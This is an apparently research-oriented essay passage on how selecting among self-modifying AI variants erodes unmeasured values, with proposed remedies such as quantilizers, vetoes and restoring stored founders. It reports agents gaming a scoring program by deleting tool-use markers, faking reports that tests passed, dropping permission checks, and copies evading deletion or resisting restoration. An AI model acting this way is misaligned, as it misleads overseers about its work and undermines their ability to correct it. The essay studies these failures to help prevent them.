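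His proposal about contracts is more promising for unaltered forks than for variants. The accounting agent could agree in advance that nine of the next ten copies will be deleted, and all ten would remember having agreed. But the alterations come after the agreement and may weaken a variant's commitment to it. Someone would then have to enforce the contract, and an outside party or a fixed program seems better suited to this than a variant with an interest in the result.

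Hanson directs much of his criticism at the idea that superorganisms would grow until they ran the world. He grants that workers doing the same range of tasks would probably be copies of one highly trained emulation and could coordinate somewhat more easily. Ten variants of one accounting agent are about the most favourable case for Shulman's argument, but that argument concerns competition between groups. Within a group, a copy that evades deletion leaves more descendants than one that accepts it, much like a cancer cell that ignores signals to stop dividing. Willingness to be deleted can spread only if groups that have it outcompete others faster than evasive copies take over within them.

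### Whether the variants are still one agent

Parfit's account gives one reason to call the variants the same agent. He distinguishes connectedness, meaning direct psychological links, from continuity, meaning overlapping chains of strong connectedness. If each winner is strongly connected to the one before, the hundredth winner is continuous with the founder even if few direct links between them remain. In this sense, the agent can survive the gradual loss of any of its values, so calling the last winner "the same agent" does not show that the founder would approve of it.

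The selection argument depends more on whether the variants want the same things. If they do, selection may still weaken their ability to notice doubtful figures, but it cannot reduce their concern about such figures, because they do not differ in that concern. Their values would also give them no reason to compete for the judge's position. If they want different things, selection can act on the difference, but the procedure is then partly a contest between agents with different goals. One cannot assume both that all the variants share the founder's goals and that selection among them is changing those goals.

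The difference can be too small to notice from the variants' choices. In the 100-round example, judges with c values of 0.12 and 0.08 would disagree on only one in 80 random pairs of variants, and most people would probably call them the same agent. Yet the warning habit tends to grow when the judge's c is 0.12 and to shrink when it is 0.08.

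## What experiments with self-modifying AI agents show

The calculations so far have used invented numbers for a hypothetical agent. A direct test of the argument would need an agent that edits itself, variants that compete on a score, and a measurement of something the score leaves out. The test would also have to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the edits. Each of the main experiments meets some of these requirements, but none meets them all.

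### A perfect score without a solution

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code and uses scores to choose which versions to modify next. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave it the new target of reducing fake tool use. When its input grew very long, the language model inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

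Zhang and colleagues scored each agent on three coding tasks for how well it prevented its language model from faking records of tool use. The agent's software put special markers in the record whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted a fake, because the model was imitating the record. On each task, an agent earned one point if the record contained no fakes and another if it used tools in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.

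Over 150 cycles, the second-best agent reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the recording of tool use and then tried ways of removing fakes from the text. The best agent scored 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. The last edit removed the markers, against instructions, which left the scoring program with nothing to detect.

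The scoring did not check whether agents followed the instruction about the markers, and breaking it produced the top score. A selector that kept only the highest scorer would have kept this agent and deleted the one with a real but partial solution. However, this is one variant in one run, so it shows that such gaming can happen but not how often. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the scoring code from the agents during self-modification, and gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it.

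The main runs contain a milder sign of a gap between score and skill. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, up from 14.0% for the starting agent. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks, it scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The 50 tasks were not unusually easy for the starting agent, which scored about the same on both sets. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the optimizer's curse could easily account for the third of the gain that did not carry over.

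Some gains also depended on the language model used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the winner of the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the winner of the Polyglot run, found using o3-mini, gained only about one point with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, though the Polyglot figures give little support for this.

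All these results are about coding. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. They monitored the agents' performance and code and found no harmful behaviour. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of safety test results from before and after self-modification.

### Programs that were safe until the rules changed

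*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* measures a property that the score left out. In its experiments, a language model, called the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small program that performs protected actions, such as releasing a record to a user who has permission. The editor has to make the program use fewer resources without breaking any rule. In each generation, it makes two altered copies, which compete with the current version if they pass the tests. The editor never changes and an outside test evaluates the results, so the program neither edits nor evaluates itself.

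A program can use fewer units by checking permissions less often. A full check uses 12 units, while looking up a permission's version number uses one. The program can therefore record that a user had permission and check again only if the number has changed. This shortcut is safe under the initial rules.

After four generations, the researchers changed the rules. In some runs, permission also depended on a grant further up the chain, and revoking that grant did not change the local version number. In the others, reclassifying a resource could put it off limits, again without changing the number. No earlier test had covered either case.

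Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised, 22 acted without authorisation under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 24 programs never did, but they tended to leave some permitted work undone. Qwen3 Coder's 24 programs stayed correct, and so did all 72 founders. The researchers added two-thirds of these runs after looking at a pilot, which could have biased the result, but the pattern was the same in both batches. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were unsafe in 7 of 8 pilot runs and 15 of 16 later ones.

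Before the rules changed, the founders' repeated checks used resources without any benefit. Selection favoured programs that used fewer resources, so it did not preserve the checks, which turned out to matter after the change. This is close to an extremal Goodhart effect, because low resource use went with correct behaviour under the old rules but not under the new ones. An accounting agent could make the same mistake if it stopped rechecking each client's tax status to save time and the law then changed.

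All three editors worked under the same selection rule, so the differences between their programs came from the edits they supplied. Selection alone does not explain the result, because it could keep a dangerous shortcut only after an editor had written one.

### How old scores kept unsafe programs in use

The researchers expanded the tests as soon as they changed the rules, so the failures were easy to detect. Whether the failures lasted depended on how the system chose the next program. The editor soon repaired the unsafe programs when it kept revising the current version. But when the system chose from an archive by old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in use for all six remaining generations. In 123 of those 132 unsafe choices, a new program that passed the updated tests was already available.

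Retesting only the program that supplied the next edit did not help, because the system still ran the old winner. Retesting programs before using them left none of them unsafe on the main tests.

A second experiment used parts of two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve (an open-source program that improves code by evolution). The researchers followed 48 histories, half edited by GPT-5.6 Sol and half by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rules changed after eight iterations. One branch of each history continued with the old scores, while in the other the researchers retested the stored programs and updated their scores before resuming the search. The table compares the selected programs after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways that the main tests did not.

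| Result in 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

By coincidence, the old scores again kept 22 unsafe programs, all from GPT-5.6 Sol. Every affected archive also held a correct program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced unsafe programs in a separate task built on Casbin, a real program for managing permissions. In that task, old scores kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories, while current tests selected none.

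An archive can therefore preserve a lost trait without bringing it back into use. The archive kept the correct programs, but they stayed unused because the system still ranked them by a test that no longer matched the world. Updating the scores solved most of the problem, but it could not reveal the three failures that appeared only on independent tests, because those tests played no part in the selection.

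### When later edits build on a failure

The core study in the same paper ran for 12 generations and included a task about user consent. For the first three generations, the tests covered only four of eight categories and left out cases such as a permission changing between requests. From the fourth generation on, the tests covered all eight.

The researchers compared two ways of making new versions in 72 matched lines of descent, editing either the current version or the founder each time. The current version could still win under either rule. Under each rule, between 61 and 63 lines became unsafe at some point. By the end, 48 lines were still unsafe under the rule of editing the current version, compared with 7 under the rule of editing the founder.

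This supports the idea that losses last longer when each round builds on the previous winner. The researchers added the missing items to the test after three generations, but two-thirds of the lines that edited the current version still ended up unsafe. Detecting a failure did not always end it, because the system kept the current version running when every candidate failed, including the current version.

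The problem was smaller when better models did the editing. When three older or smaller models started from the same 42 unsafe programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the current version, compared with one when the models edited the founder. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Programs that had to pass the full tests from the start ended fully correct and still used over 43% fewer resources to run than their founders, not counting the resources used for testing. The tasks were small, every founder was already correct, and people had written the rules down precisely. An agent would not have such a test for something it cares about but cannot specify.

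### Separating selection from training and memory

Agents can also lose good behaviour when no copies compete. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change through training, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). In three of these four cases, the loss did not involve selection among variants.

| What changes | How it changes | Do variants compete on a score? | Effect on safety |
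| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The model trains on tasks it generates | No | Fell in every model trained this way |
| Memory | The agent stores lessons from earlier tasks | No | Refusal of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | The agent writes tools and reuses them | No | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases, with no earlier figure for comparison |
| Workflow | A search keeps the sequence that solves most coding tasks | Yes | Refusal of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

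In the training experiments, safety declined even when the tasks a model generated contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues followed two models through 200 training steps and found that safety gradually declined.

The decline could be more sudden in agents with memory. One simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. This is a Goodhart effect, because the rating was a proxy, and it occurred in a single agent with no rivals. In a related set of 40 test cases, memory was clearly the cause, because the same language models gave no unsafe responses without it. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

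In the tool experiments, agents often wrote insecure tools and accepted dangerous ones. Shao and colleagues do not report how often agents did this at the start, so the experiments do not show that repeated self-modification makes the problem worse.

Only the workflow experiment resembles the accounting agent's procedure. A search program called AFlow altered the workflow around a fixed language model for 20 iterations, and Shao and colleagues selected the version that did best on coding tasks. That score did not measure whether the agent refused harmful requests, and refusals almost disappeared.

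The winning workflow solved each task three times and then chose one of the answers. Shao and colleagues found that it could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous one if the request was harmful. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. Making several attempts often helps with coding, so the same feature plausibly raised the score and lowered the refusal rate.

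But Shao and colleagues compare only the first workflow with the winner, which cannot show how much of the loss came from selection. The Price equation divides such a change into a part due to selection and a part due to the alterations. The alterations caused most of the loss if most of the losing workflows also refused less often than the original, but selection did if the losers refused about as often as before. To find out, someone would have to test the losers or repeat the search with winners chosen without regard to score, as in Rong He's comparison run.

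Relaxing the selection rule would make it easier for an agent to keep its habit of refusing harmful requests, but it would not help an agent that loses the habit through training or memory.

### Stated values that persisted

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the best evidence that values can survive repeated self-modification. Stroganov let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. He told the models to improve themselves in some runs and to make themselves happier in others, and gave them no goal in the rest.

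The models edited themselves and judged the results, with no outside score. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. These values were in the first prompt the models wrote and remained through later versions. No model adopted a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 iterations, and its prompts still contained the shared values.

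This suggests that an unscored value need not drift away over a hundred rounds. In the earlier 100-round example, nothing pulled the warning habit back to its original strength. Stroganov's experiment may have had such a pull, because the same unmodified language model wrote every prompt, so a value missing from one version could return in the next. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-modification. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The values probably came from the model's original training, which the procedure could not change. An agent that altered its own weights would not have this fixed source of values.

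The wording was less stable than the broad result suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all the words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. This may only be a change of style. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with an eight-word prompt, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together," which omits helpfulness but does not contradict it.

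Some runs also involved little selection. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 adopted only 25 of 88. Stroganov then checked whether the adopted changes were improvements. He generated new answers with the old and new prompts and had the model, running on the old prompt, compare them without being told which prompt had produced which answer. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he reversed the order of the answers.

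GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. Its prompts changed a great deal over the long run but its answers apparently did not, so the run is weak evidence that values survive change. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new prompt's in 3, although it had adopted every new prompt. It had been accepting changes that its earlier version would more often have rejected in a blind test.

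Luck may have contributed to such mistakes. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which the models explained or evaluated their changes, and found no mention of the possibility that a difference between two prompts was due to chance. An agent that judges its own changes without accounting for chance is exposed to the optimizer's curse in every round.

Stroganov emphasises that he measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. A model's behaviour can differ from what its prompt specifies even when its weights stay fixed. In Shao and colleagues' memory experiment, the language model did not change, yet it refused far fewer harmful requests once it had stored lessons from earlier work. Likewise, the accounting agent's instructions could keep a line about warning clients for a hundred rounds while the warnings became rare, and someone would have to count the warnings to notice.

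## Rules that keep slack inside the selection step

The accounting agent writes the test for its variants, decides whether to make ten of them or 10,000, and can stop after any round. An animal competing with its rivals controls none of these things. This control is the main reason to hope that an agent can select among its own copies without losing its unmeasured values.

The simplest change is to stop sooner. In the 100-round example where warnings lower the score, the warning rate falls on average from 90% to about 87% after 20 rounds and about 66% after 100. The more of the improvement that comes in the first 20 rounds, the less the agent gives up by stopping there. An agent that wants to continue needs a rule that selects less strongly for high scores.

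### Picking at random from the top tenth

The agent could pick at random from the best tenth of its variants instead of keeping the top scorer. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor calls such a selector a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as choosing at random from the top fraction of some base distribution, ranked by expected utility. For the accounting agent, the base distribution is the mix of variants that its alterations produce, and the variants are ranked by test score. If the fraction, q, is 1, the score doesn't affect the choice, and as q shrinks, the choice approaches the top scorer.

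A quantilizer limits harm even when nobody has measured the harm or thought of it. The argument has three steps:

1. Let D(a) be the probability that an alteration produces variant a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer keeps it. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides the probabilities inside it by q and sets the rest to zero. Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every variant.
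2. Let h(a) be the harm that variant a does, which is never negative. The expected harm of the chosen variant is the sum of Q(a)h(a).
3. That sum is at most the sum of D(a)h(a)/q, which is 1/q times the expected harm of a variant chosen without looking at the score.

A similar limit holds when the agent tests n variants and picks at random from the best k. Variant a appears nD(a) times on average, and the agent picks each appearance with probability at most 1/k, so harm rises at most n/k-fold. Suppose one alteration in 1,000 produces a variant that deletes clients' old records, which the work test does not check. Keeping only the best of 100 (k = 1) could install such a variant in up to 10% of rounds, compared with up to 1% for a random pick from the top ten (k = 10).

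The table gives the price in score, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | Average score of the variant kept, in standard deviations above the mean | Most that expected harm can rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 10-fold |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 100 | 1.73 | 10-fold |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 100-fold |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 | 2.65 | 100-fold |

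With unlimited variants, a random pick from the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm does better. But a random pick from the top 10 of 100 variants averages only 0.19 standard deviations more than the best of 10, and it takes ten times as many tests. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues similarly that quantilizing samples from AI models takes a lot of computation for a small amount of optimisation, and probably cannot compete with training bigger models for longer.

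### What the limit on harm leaves out

The guarantee is most useful against rare disasters and helps less with common failures. If the agent's variants miss 10% of doubtful figures on average, a tenfold limit allows the chosen variant to miss all of them.

A quantilizer also doesn't improve the trade-off between the score and a habit that lowers it. In the earlier case, skill and error have equal spreads and the warning habit has a correlation of −0.2 with the score. Keeping the best of 100 copies weakens the habit by 0.50 standard deviations and raises skill by 1.77. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth weakens the habit by 0.35 and raises skill by 1.24. The habit declines more slowly only because the weaker selection slows all the changes in the same proportion.

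The quantilizer does better when the top scores include something pathological. In the earlier example, where one variant in 1,000 triggers a scoring bug, the top-scoring of 1,000 variants had an average skill of 0.97 because it usually triggered the bug. A variant picked at random from the top tenth would have an average skill of about 1.23 and would trigger the bug only 1% of the time.

The limit also depends on treating everything unmeasured as a possible harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides performance into an explicit reward, which the system can observe, and an implicit reward, which it can't. If the implicit reward is never above zero and averages at least −k over the base distribution, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. This is the best guarantee available under those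 conditions. It fails if unmeasured benefits can be very large. For example, one variant in 50 might spot frauds whose discovery is worth more to clients than all the harm the other variants do. The variants then look harmless on average, but the top tenth by score may not include the one that spots frauds. Carey proves that if unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, a guarantee is possible only if selection ignores the score.

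Carey also compared three methods on three simulated tasks that had misleading scores. One method maximised the score, another imitated human players, and quantilizers imitated only the players' higher-scoring attempts. In the first task, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for moving to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop along without falling but earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as undesirable.

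Maximising the score led to poor real performance in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better each time. Only the strictest quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of attempts, clearly improved on plain imitation, and only with the hopping robot. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was the pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. A programmed quantilizer learns from a limited sample of attempts and copies them imperfectly, so it may lose more than the theory allows. In the accounting agent's terms, the quantilizers were safer than keeping the top-scoring copy but often no better than choosing a copy without a test.

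### Accepting any variant that is good enough

A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a quantilizer. The agent could accept a random variant that scores at least 80. If one variant in five reaches 80, this is the same as picking at random from the top fifth, and expected harm rises at most fivefold. But if the agent raises the threshold to 95, which perhaps one variant in 10,000 reaches, the limit becomes 10,000-fold. A quantilizer fixes the fraction of variants it picks from, so the limit on harm stays the same while the minimum score varies.

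A rule that accepts any variant scoring within three points of the best has a different weakness. It leaves plenty of slack when many variants have similar scores, but when one is far ahead, no other qualifies and the agent has to keep the top scorer. A variant that exploits an error in the test is likely to be far ahead.

Setting a threshold is a form of satisficing, or looking for an option that is good enough. A common objection is that a satisficer may create a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to reach any threshold. One of the accounting agent's variants might pass by making thousands of copies of itself and keeping the best, which would bring back the selection the threshold was meant to weaken. MIRI suggests that quantilizers can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is rare in the base distribution. The protection therefore depends on the agent's usual edits. If most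 of them remove warnings, a quantilizer's random pick from the top tenth will usually be a variant without warnings.

### The guarantee over many rounds

Quantilizing can make a particular winner up to 1/q times as likely in each round, so a particular sequence of winners over R rounds can become up to (1/q)^R times as likely. This limit reaches a million after six rounds if the agent selects from the top tenth, or after 20 rounds if it selects from the top half. The real increase will be far smaller unless harmful variants score well round after round, but the agent could no longer use the guarantee to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster. MIRI reports a related weakness, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

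The agent could spread a single tenfold limit over 100 rounds by rejecting only the lowest-scoring 2.3% of variants each time, which would raise the average score by about 0.055 standard deviations per round. That might add up to a large gain if the alterations did no harm on average, but in the accounting example the alterations seem to lower scores by about two points. If scores have a standard deviation of five points, rejecting the worst 2.3% would recover less than 0.3 points, and the agent would get worse every round.

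The comparison behind the guarantee also gets worse. After 100 rounds, the limit is set relative to the harm expected from an agent altered 100 times without selection, which could barely do bookkeeping. Making every variant directly from the founder would keep both the limit and the comparison as they are after one round, but improvements could not build on one another.

### Adding noise to the test

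Selection has limited precision, and biologists call one such limit the drift barrier. Because luck affects which members of a population reproduce, a fitness difference much smaller than one divided by the population size hardly affects which trait takes over. In a standard model with 1,000 individuals, each with a single parent, a new mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% spreads to the whole population about 90% as often as one with no effect. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% almost never does.

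This suggests that the agent could mask the effect of warnings on scores by making its test noisier, either by using fewer jobs or by adding a random number to each score. If warning clients lowers a variant's score by half a point and luck moves scores by ten, the top scorer will often be a variant that warns clients.

Adding noise to the score slows the loss of a habit that lowers it, but selection still works against the habit on average. Suppose luck makes up half the variance of the score in the 100-round example, where the habit's correlation with the score is −0.1. If the agent adds noise until luck makes up 90%, the correlation weakens to about −0.045 and the habit's expected loss falls from 1.5 to 0.7 in log odds. The steady loss then overtakes the habit's random wandering after about 210 rounds instead of 42.

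Extra noise also slows improvement, because it reduces the heritable gain in score by the same factor as the loss of the habit. The agent therefore gives up as much of the habit per point gained as before. Noise does not stop random wandering or damage from alterations. A noisy test mainly gives the agent more time to notice the loss, if it is measuring the habit in some other way.

### Giving values a veto

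If the agent knows that it cares about warnings, it can test for them directly. For example, it could show each variant 200 doubtful figures and reject any variant that reports fewer than 85% of them, however well it scores on the 100 jobs. A variant that reports more than 85% gets no extra credit.

The veto protects only a minimum rate, so selection can still reduce the habit to that level. In the version of the 100-round example where the habit lowers the score, its rate would fall from 90% to around 85% in about 30 rounds. The veto would then hold it near 85% against continued selection for score. From that point, the veto would also slow gains in score. When the parent is at the minimum, about half of its ten variants fail, which leaves about five to choose from. The best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

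The veto is also a proxy and has its own errors. A variant that really reports 82% of doubtful figures has about a 16% chance of reaching 85% on a test of 200. If the agent tests ten such variants, at least one will pass about four times in five, and if that one also has the best score, the agent keeps it. Using more figures reduces this problem, but it does not help if the figures are all of one kind, or if the variants can recognise the check and send warnings only during it.

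Still, a veto selects less strongly than a ranking does for variants that benefit from its errors. By the same argument as for quantilizers, a check that 90% of variants pass can raise any other expected harm by at most 11%, because rejecting the rest makes no remaining variant more than 1/0.9 times as likely. A check that only 1% of variants pass could raise it 100-fold. Vetoes are therefore safest when they reject few variants. An agent that combines many strict checks is again selecting strongly, now for variants that are good at passing checks.

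The agent could also keep a second set of doubtful figures and never use it to reject variants. If variants continue to pass the veto while their results on the second set fall, they are probably overfitted to the veto. Once the agent starts rejecting variants for their results on the second set, it needs a third set for this check.

### What SAHOO measured

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested value checks on a language model that repeatedly revised its own answers. The model, Qwen3-8B, worked on 63 tasks in each of three areas (coding, mathematics and truthfulness) and could revise each answer up to 20 times. The system checked each revision in two main ways. It applied a list of explicit constraints, such as producing valid code or not inventing facts, and it computed a Goal Drift Index, which measured how far the answer had moved from the model's first one. The index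 was a weighted sum of changes in meaning (0.38), the statistical distribution of answers (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12).

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to 18 tasks that people had labelled for drift. Revision stopped if the index passed the threshold or an answer satisfied none of the constraints. Instead of vetoing an answer that broke only some constraints, the system listed the problems in the next prompt and asked the model to fix them.

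| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Broken constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model never broke the constraints in coding and mathematics, where a program can check most of them. In truthfulness it broke them 170 times, including 91 fabrications. This suggests that checks are least reliable for the values that are hardest to state, although truthfulness may also be harder for the model. Sahoo and colleagues found that early revisions improved quality the most per unit of drift. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, which supports ending the search early.

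The results are weaker evidence that the checks provided the protection. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the checks, and say only that an unchecked system would probably have drifted more. No variants competed for survival. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled down within 20 cycles, 27.5% in some places and about 91% in others.

A more basic problem is that the index measures how much an answer changes, not whether the change matters. Correcting a wrong answer can move it a long way, but it hardly moves if a ten-page set of accounts loses a sentence warning the client. The index also cannot detect a flaw that was there from the start, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares each answer with the model's first one. It can still catch small changes that add up, as a comparison with the founder can.

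### Bringing back an earlier version

A stored founder keeps everything the agent valued at the start, including values nobody has thought to test. Storing it is easy, but returning it to use is hard if the agent ranks its stored versions only by score. In the accounting example, the founder scored 78 and the first winner 84. The agent will never choose the founder over that winner, and each later improvement puts the founder further behind. The lost value therefore stays in the stored copy and does not return to the version in use.

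Something else has to trigger the restoration. It could be a regular comparison between the current version and the founder, a complaint from a client, or an outside party with authority to restore the founder. For the comparison to detect a fall in the warning rate from 90% to 85%, the agent would need to try both versions on about 350 doubtful figures. The current version should probably not have the final say, because it may oppose the restoration.

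Restoring the founder also throws away every improvement since the start, which gives the agent a reason to delay restoring it. A less drastic policy is to let the founder judge the variants while later versions do the work, which keeps the judge's standards fixed. This policy works less well as the variants become more capable, because the founder may no longer understand what they are doing.

Agents that check permissions have the same choice when a test fails. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* compares keeping the current program with restoring the founder, returning to a stored program that passes the current tests, or pausing until some program passes. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Restoring the founder ended the unsafe behaviour in all 14, while keeping the current program ended it in none. But restoring the founder is safe only if it still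 works under present conditions. When the researchers changed the rules so that every earlier program failed, the safe option was to pause.

Old versions therefore need rechecking before use, and this is the most compute-intensive part of keeping an archive. Running 200 stored variants through the work test takes 20,000 jobs each time.

If the agent archives only top scorers, every stored variant has come through the same selection. It could instead reserve a place for the variant with the highest warning rate, if it has a test for that. To preserve values it has no test for, it could store variants at random. If nine variants in ten still warn clients, five random ones will almost certainly include at least one that does. Random storage doesn't require anyone to know in advance that warnings matter, but someone still has to notice later that they have disappeared. An outside party might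 notice by comparing the old variants' work with the current version's.

### When slack raises the score

Alexander's *Studies On Slack* gives an agent a reason to keep slack even if it cares only about its score. The essay compares evolution under perfect competition to water on a landscape where low ground means high fitness. The water settles in the first hollow and never crosses a small rise to reach a deeper one nearby. Weaker competition lets a population cross the rise, as in his example of an eye whose three parts are useless until all are present.

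The accounting agent could face such a rise. Suppose a better way of matching invoices to payments has three parts, each of which slows the agent and lowers its score by one point until all three are in place. Together they raise the score by ten points. The parts must be added in order, and one alteration in 50 adds the next part. If the test involves no luck and the agent always keeps the best of its ten variants, it will never accept the first part. If it instead picks at random among variants within one point of the best, it needs about 50 rounds for the first part and 50 for the second. The third takes only about five, because no other variant scores within one point of one that has all three parts. This assumes that the variants are otherwise equal and that later alterations don't remove the parts.

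Without selection, the agent would need 50 rounds for the third part too, and later alterations would gradually destroy the whole system. Alexander likewise argues that the best results come from somewhere between total competition and no competition.

An agent may already have some of this slack because its test is noisy. On a test of 100 jobs, where luck moves scores by about 4.3 points, a variant with one useless part would still win about one round in 15, compared with about one in 10 for each of the others. The noise that slows the loss of warnings also helps unfinished improvements survive, so a longer, more accurate test would make their survival less likely.

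Slack is hard to obtain in nature because an animal that competes less hard than its neighbours leaves fewer descendants. Alexander's answer is a two-layer system in which the outer layer sets rules for the inner one. For example, bodies restrain their cells, and universities give researchers tenure so they can spend years on work that produces few papers at first. The accounting agent already has this arrangement, because it sets rules that its variants cannot opt out of.

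Outer rules can have unintended results, however. Alexander describes an experiment in which researchers removed groups of insects that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Some instead evolved to eat one another's young. The rule limited the size of the group but not how the insects kept it small. Similarly, if an agent gives its variants a time limit, they could meet it by dropping the warnings.

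Slack that allows a one-point loss so that an unfinished improvement can raise the score later will also allow a habit of warning clients that lowers the score by half a point. The habit survives even though it never improves the test result. But slack protects it this way only while the agent can't tell such a habit from an unfinished improvement. An agent with enough foresight could design all three parts of the invoice system in a single edit and reach the higher score directly. It would then need slack less for performance, and would have to keep it because it wanted the warnings.

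## Whether outside competition removes the slack

Suppose the accounting agent now has a rival that serves the same kind of client, always keeps its top-scoring variant and cares only about growing. If the accounting agent selects more gently so that it goes on warning clients, it may earn less than the rival, which can spend the difference on hardware and new business. Whether the accounting agent can keep selecting gently depends mainly on whether its disadvantage compounds.

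### Costs that compound and costs that don't

Suppose the two agents start with equal resources and reinvest their earnings after every round. Each round, the gentler agent's resources are multiplied by a factor 1% smaller than the rival's. After R rounds it has 0.99^R times as much as the rival, or about 37% as much after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

A one-time loss does far less damage. If the agent uses a tenth of its resources to build a good test for warnings and then grows as fast as the rival, it stays at 90% of the rival's resources however long the competition lasts.

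The gap also stays bounded if improvements run out. Suppose both agents start with growth factors 2% below the best that any variant could reach. The rival's harder selection closes a tenth of the remaining distance each round, and the other agent's gentler selection closes a twentieth. The gentler agent grows more slowly at first, but its growth factor catches up, and it ends with about 82% of the rival's resources.

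| Gentler agent's disadvantage | Resources relative to rival after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 1% less every round | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Pays 10% once | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approaches the same limit more slowly | 97% | 82% | 82% |

The third case assumes that both agents approach the same limit, which is true if gentle selection only slows the search. But if warnings still take time from paid work after every other improvement has been made, the agent that sends them has a lower limit than its rival, and its disadvantage compounds. An agent may therefore be able to stay competitive while using a gentler search, but not if it keeps the habit of sending warnings that it hoped to protect.

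Even a permanent cost can slow the agent's growth only slightly. If the rival grows by 5% a round by reinvesting its earnings, and warnings cost the agent 1% of its earnings, the agent grows by 4.95%. After 100 rounds it has about 95% of the rival's resources, and it takes about 2,100 rounds to fall to 37%. The agent would have to give up about a fifth of its earnings to produce the 1% difference in the first row. If clients will pay extra for warnings, they may cost the agent nothing.

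### Losing resources and losing share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one type of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the losers' resources pass to the winners until the losers die out. In the second, the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, but they make up a shrinking fraction of the population and control a shrinking fraction of its wealth.

Slack threatens an agent's share of resources before it threatens the amount the agent has. If the rival grows by 5% a round and the gentler agent by 3.95%, the gentler agent has 48 times its original resources after 100 rounds, but its share of the two agents' combined resources has fallen from 50% to 27%.

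In a market that cannot grow, an agent whose share shrinks also loses resources. If the two agents divide 1,000 clients in proportion to their resources, the gentler one goes from 500 clients to 268 in 100 rounds. If it needs 50 clients to pay for its hardware, it fails after about 293 rounds. Rivals can also drive up the price of hardware, take resources by force or, as Bostrom suggests, influence governments to pass laws in their favour. He doubts that agents with other interests could forever protect their property from growth-maximising competitors.

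Bostrom considers the second sense a disaster too, because the winners consume resources that others would have put to better use. The accounting agent would agree if it wants clients everywhere to receive warnings. If it only wants to treat its own clients well, it can ignore its share as long as it can pay its costs.

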